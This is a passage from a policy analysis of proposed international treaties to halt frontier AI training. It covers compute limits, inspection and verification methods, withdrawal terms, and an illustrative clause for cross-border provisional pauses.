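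But supply controls take years to work. A French site that already has its chips could finish a six-month run long before those chips wore out, so the coalition would still need France to act. MIRI also acknowledges that outsiders could attract researchers, undercut companies in member countries and find ways to train with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. This progress is their main reason for proposing limits on research as well as hardware.

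*The Closing Window* (2026) identifies another assumption, that the United States and China can each bring their allies into a deal. It warns that this may stop being true as more countries develop AI and fewer align clearly with either power. The disputes over the Siberian pipeline and Huawei suggest it was never entirely true of American allies.

*The Closing Window* also considers whether leaders would be unwilling to punish violations, and argues that a government worried enough to stop its own developers would probably be worried enough to stop others. That is plausible for the two countries leading the coalition, but less convincing for a country that never shared their fear and joined to keep its supply of chips.

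MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany. Such alliances show that a severe enough threat can overcome hostility. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when Churchill offered his support, whereas governments joining the treaty would be acting on a forecast. MIRI concedes that critics could reasonably call the AI threat unclear, but expects it to become clearer.

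### Proving that the machines have stopped

A host state that pauses a data centre will want proof that the other sites have stopped too. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most technical methods for checking compliance need years of research. They think physical inspections can often replace these methods if governments let inspectors in.

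A complete halt is the easiest kind to check. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and an electricity meter would show whether they had stopped. It is much harder to check that a site has stopped training while it still answers customers' requests. For that case, Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. Each group of perhaps 128 chips could send out text but could not exchange data fast enough to join an efficient large training run. Inspectors could probably impose this limit with minor changes to existing equipment, but better methods for training across scattered machines would make it less reliable.

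Governments have hidden large programmes from treaty partners before, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly developed biological weapons on a huge scale after joining the 1972 convention that bans them. Data centres are harder to hide than laboratories, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. Among allies, a company is more likely to cheat than a government, and might tell its host government that a training run had stopped when it had not.

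### Who could misuse the powers

MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body lower the training limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible safeguard, but the inspectors' power to refuse a run has no such limit. An American inspector could keep blocking a French company for commercial reasons, and the French finance minister suspects American developers of wanting this. Britain would also have to let a Chinese inspector into its data centres, and the technical body's staff would see all the code and data for a monitored run. The draft's rules against copying may not reassure a company with valuable secrets.

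Governments would also monitor researchers' employment and interview them about their work. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse this, but argue that continuing AI development is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, could gain unrivalled power. This argument is serious only if superintelligence is fairly close. Governments don't need to track researchers for a pause of a few weeks.

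### Leaving the treaty

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such a treaty might end. None of the earlier treaties it surveys sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has succeeded. Most mainly cover how a single country can leave.

| Treaty or proposal | Notice before leaving | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan's notice in 1934 ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
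| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year | The United States has left twice |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | – |
| Finke | 4 months | – |

Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If an outsider began to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. The treaty would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the computing limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

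Under Finke's terms, a French government that changed its mind could let the hypothetical company resume large training runs after four months. Scher and colleagues' terms would require France to wait a year and remove or disable its large clusters first. Even then, other members could take action against France if it tried to build superintelligence.

Finke argues that states are more willing to join a treaty, and less likely to cheat, if they can leave. Scher and colleagues worry that one departure would restart the race, so their disarmament rule would require a departing country to give up its chips. The rule would be very effective if obeyed, but a country that leaves in order to train a model has little reason to comply. North Korea kept its nuclear programme when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rule might still help by giving the other members a year's warning and an agreed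 reason for sanctions.

### A specimen clause

Allies could agree on something much smaller than MIRI's treaty. The illustrative clause below combines procedures that governments already use in other fields, though no government has proposed it.

1. A member that has ordered a developer to stop training or running an AI system, and has stopped the developer's machines on its own territory, may ask another member for a provisional pause.
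2. The requesting member sends a certified copy of the order, a list of the sites and activities it covers, and a short statement of the danger. Each member keeps an official on duty at all hours to receive requests, and keeps them secret until the pause begins.
3. Within 12 hours, the receiving member orders the developer and its cloud companies to stop the listed activities and preserve the model's weights and records. It does not have to decide first whether the system is dangerous.
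4. The receiving member may refuse all or part of the request only if the requesting member's own machines are still running, the order discriminates by nationality, or the pause would endanger lives and no exemption would prevent this. It gives its reasons within the same 12 hours.
5. Within 14 days, the requesting member lets the receiving member's experts examine the evidence and, where possible, test the system.
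6. The pause ends after 56 days, or earlier if the requesting member lifts its own order. The receiving member may extend it once, by up to 56 days, if it finds that the danger is serious.
7. The requesting member pays for direct losses caused by the pause, except those of a developer that concealed the danger. Nobody who obeys is liable for breaking a contract.

The clause takes its quick start from insolvency courts and its narrow grounds for refusal from British law on foreign bank resolutions. The 56-day period comes from Britain's urgent sanctions procedure. The nationality rule would have excluded the June 2026 order in its original form. Paying for idle chips should be affordable during a short pause, though customers' losses could add a lot to the cost.

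Each country would have to pass a law before the clause could work, and Japan would need the most new powers. The United States would have to take on the same duty to act on requests from Britain, France and Japan. A president who wants American companies to lead may find that hard to accept, but without that duty the clause would look like a way for Washington to give orders to its allies.

A member could still break its promise. The others could suspend its right to make requests, but this would have little effect on a country that never expected to make one. A stronger penalty would be to tie the clause to chip exports, with easier licences for members that comply. A halt longer than 112 days would require convincing the host state, which would have to use its ordinary laws.

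### No agreed text by December 2026

Public support for a limit on AI has grown faster than negotiations have progressed. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Neither that statement, the AI employees' petition of July 2026, nor Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September created a duty for any government. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said in January that they favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

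No government appears to have proposed a treaty under which one country would enforce another's halt. The G7 leaders' statement in June contained no such commitment.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closest to a binding treaty, and the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan have all signed it. It requires members to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. But it lets them exclude national security, generally does not cover systems still in development, and does not oblige members to enforce each other's bans.
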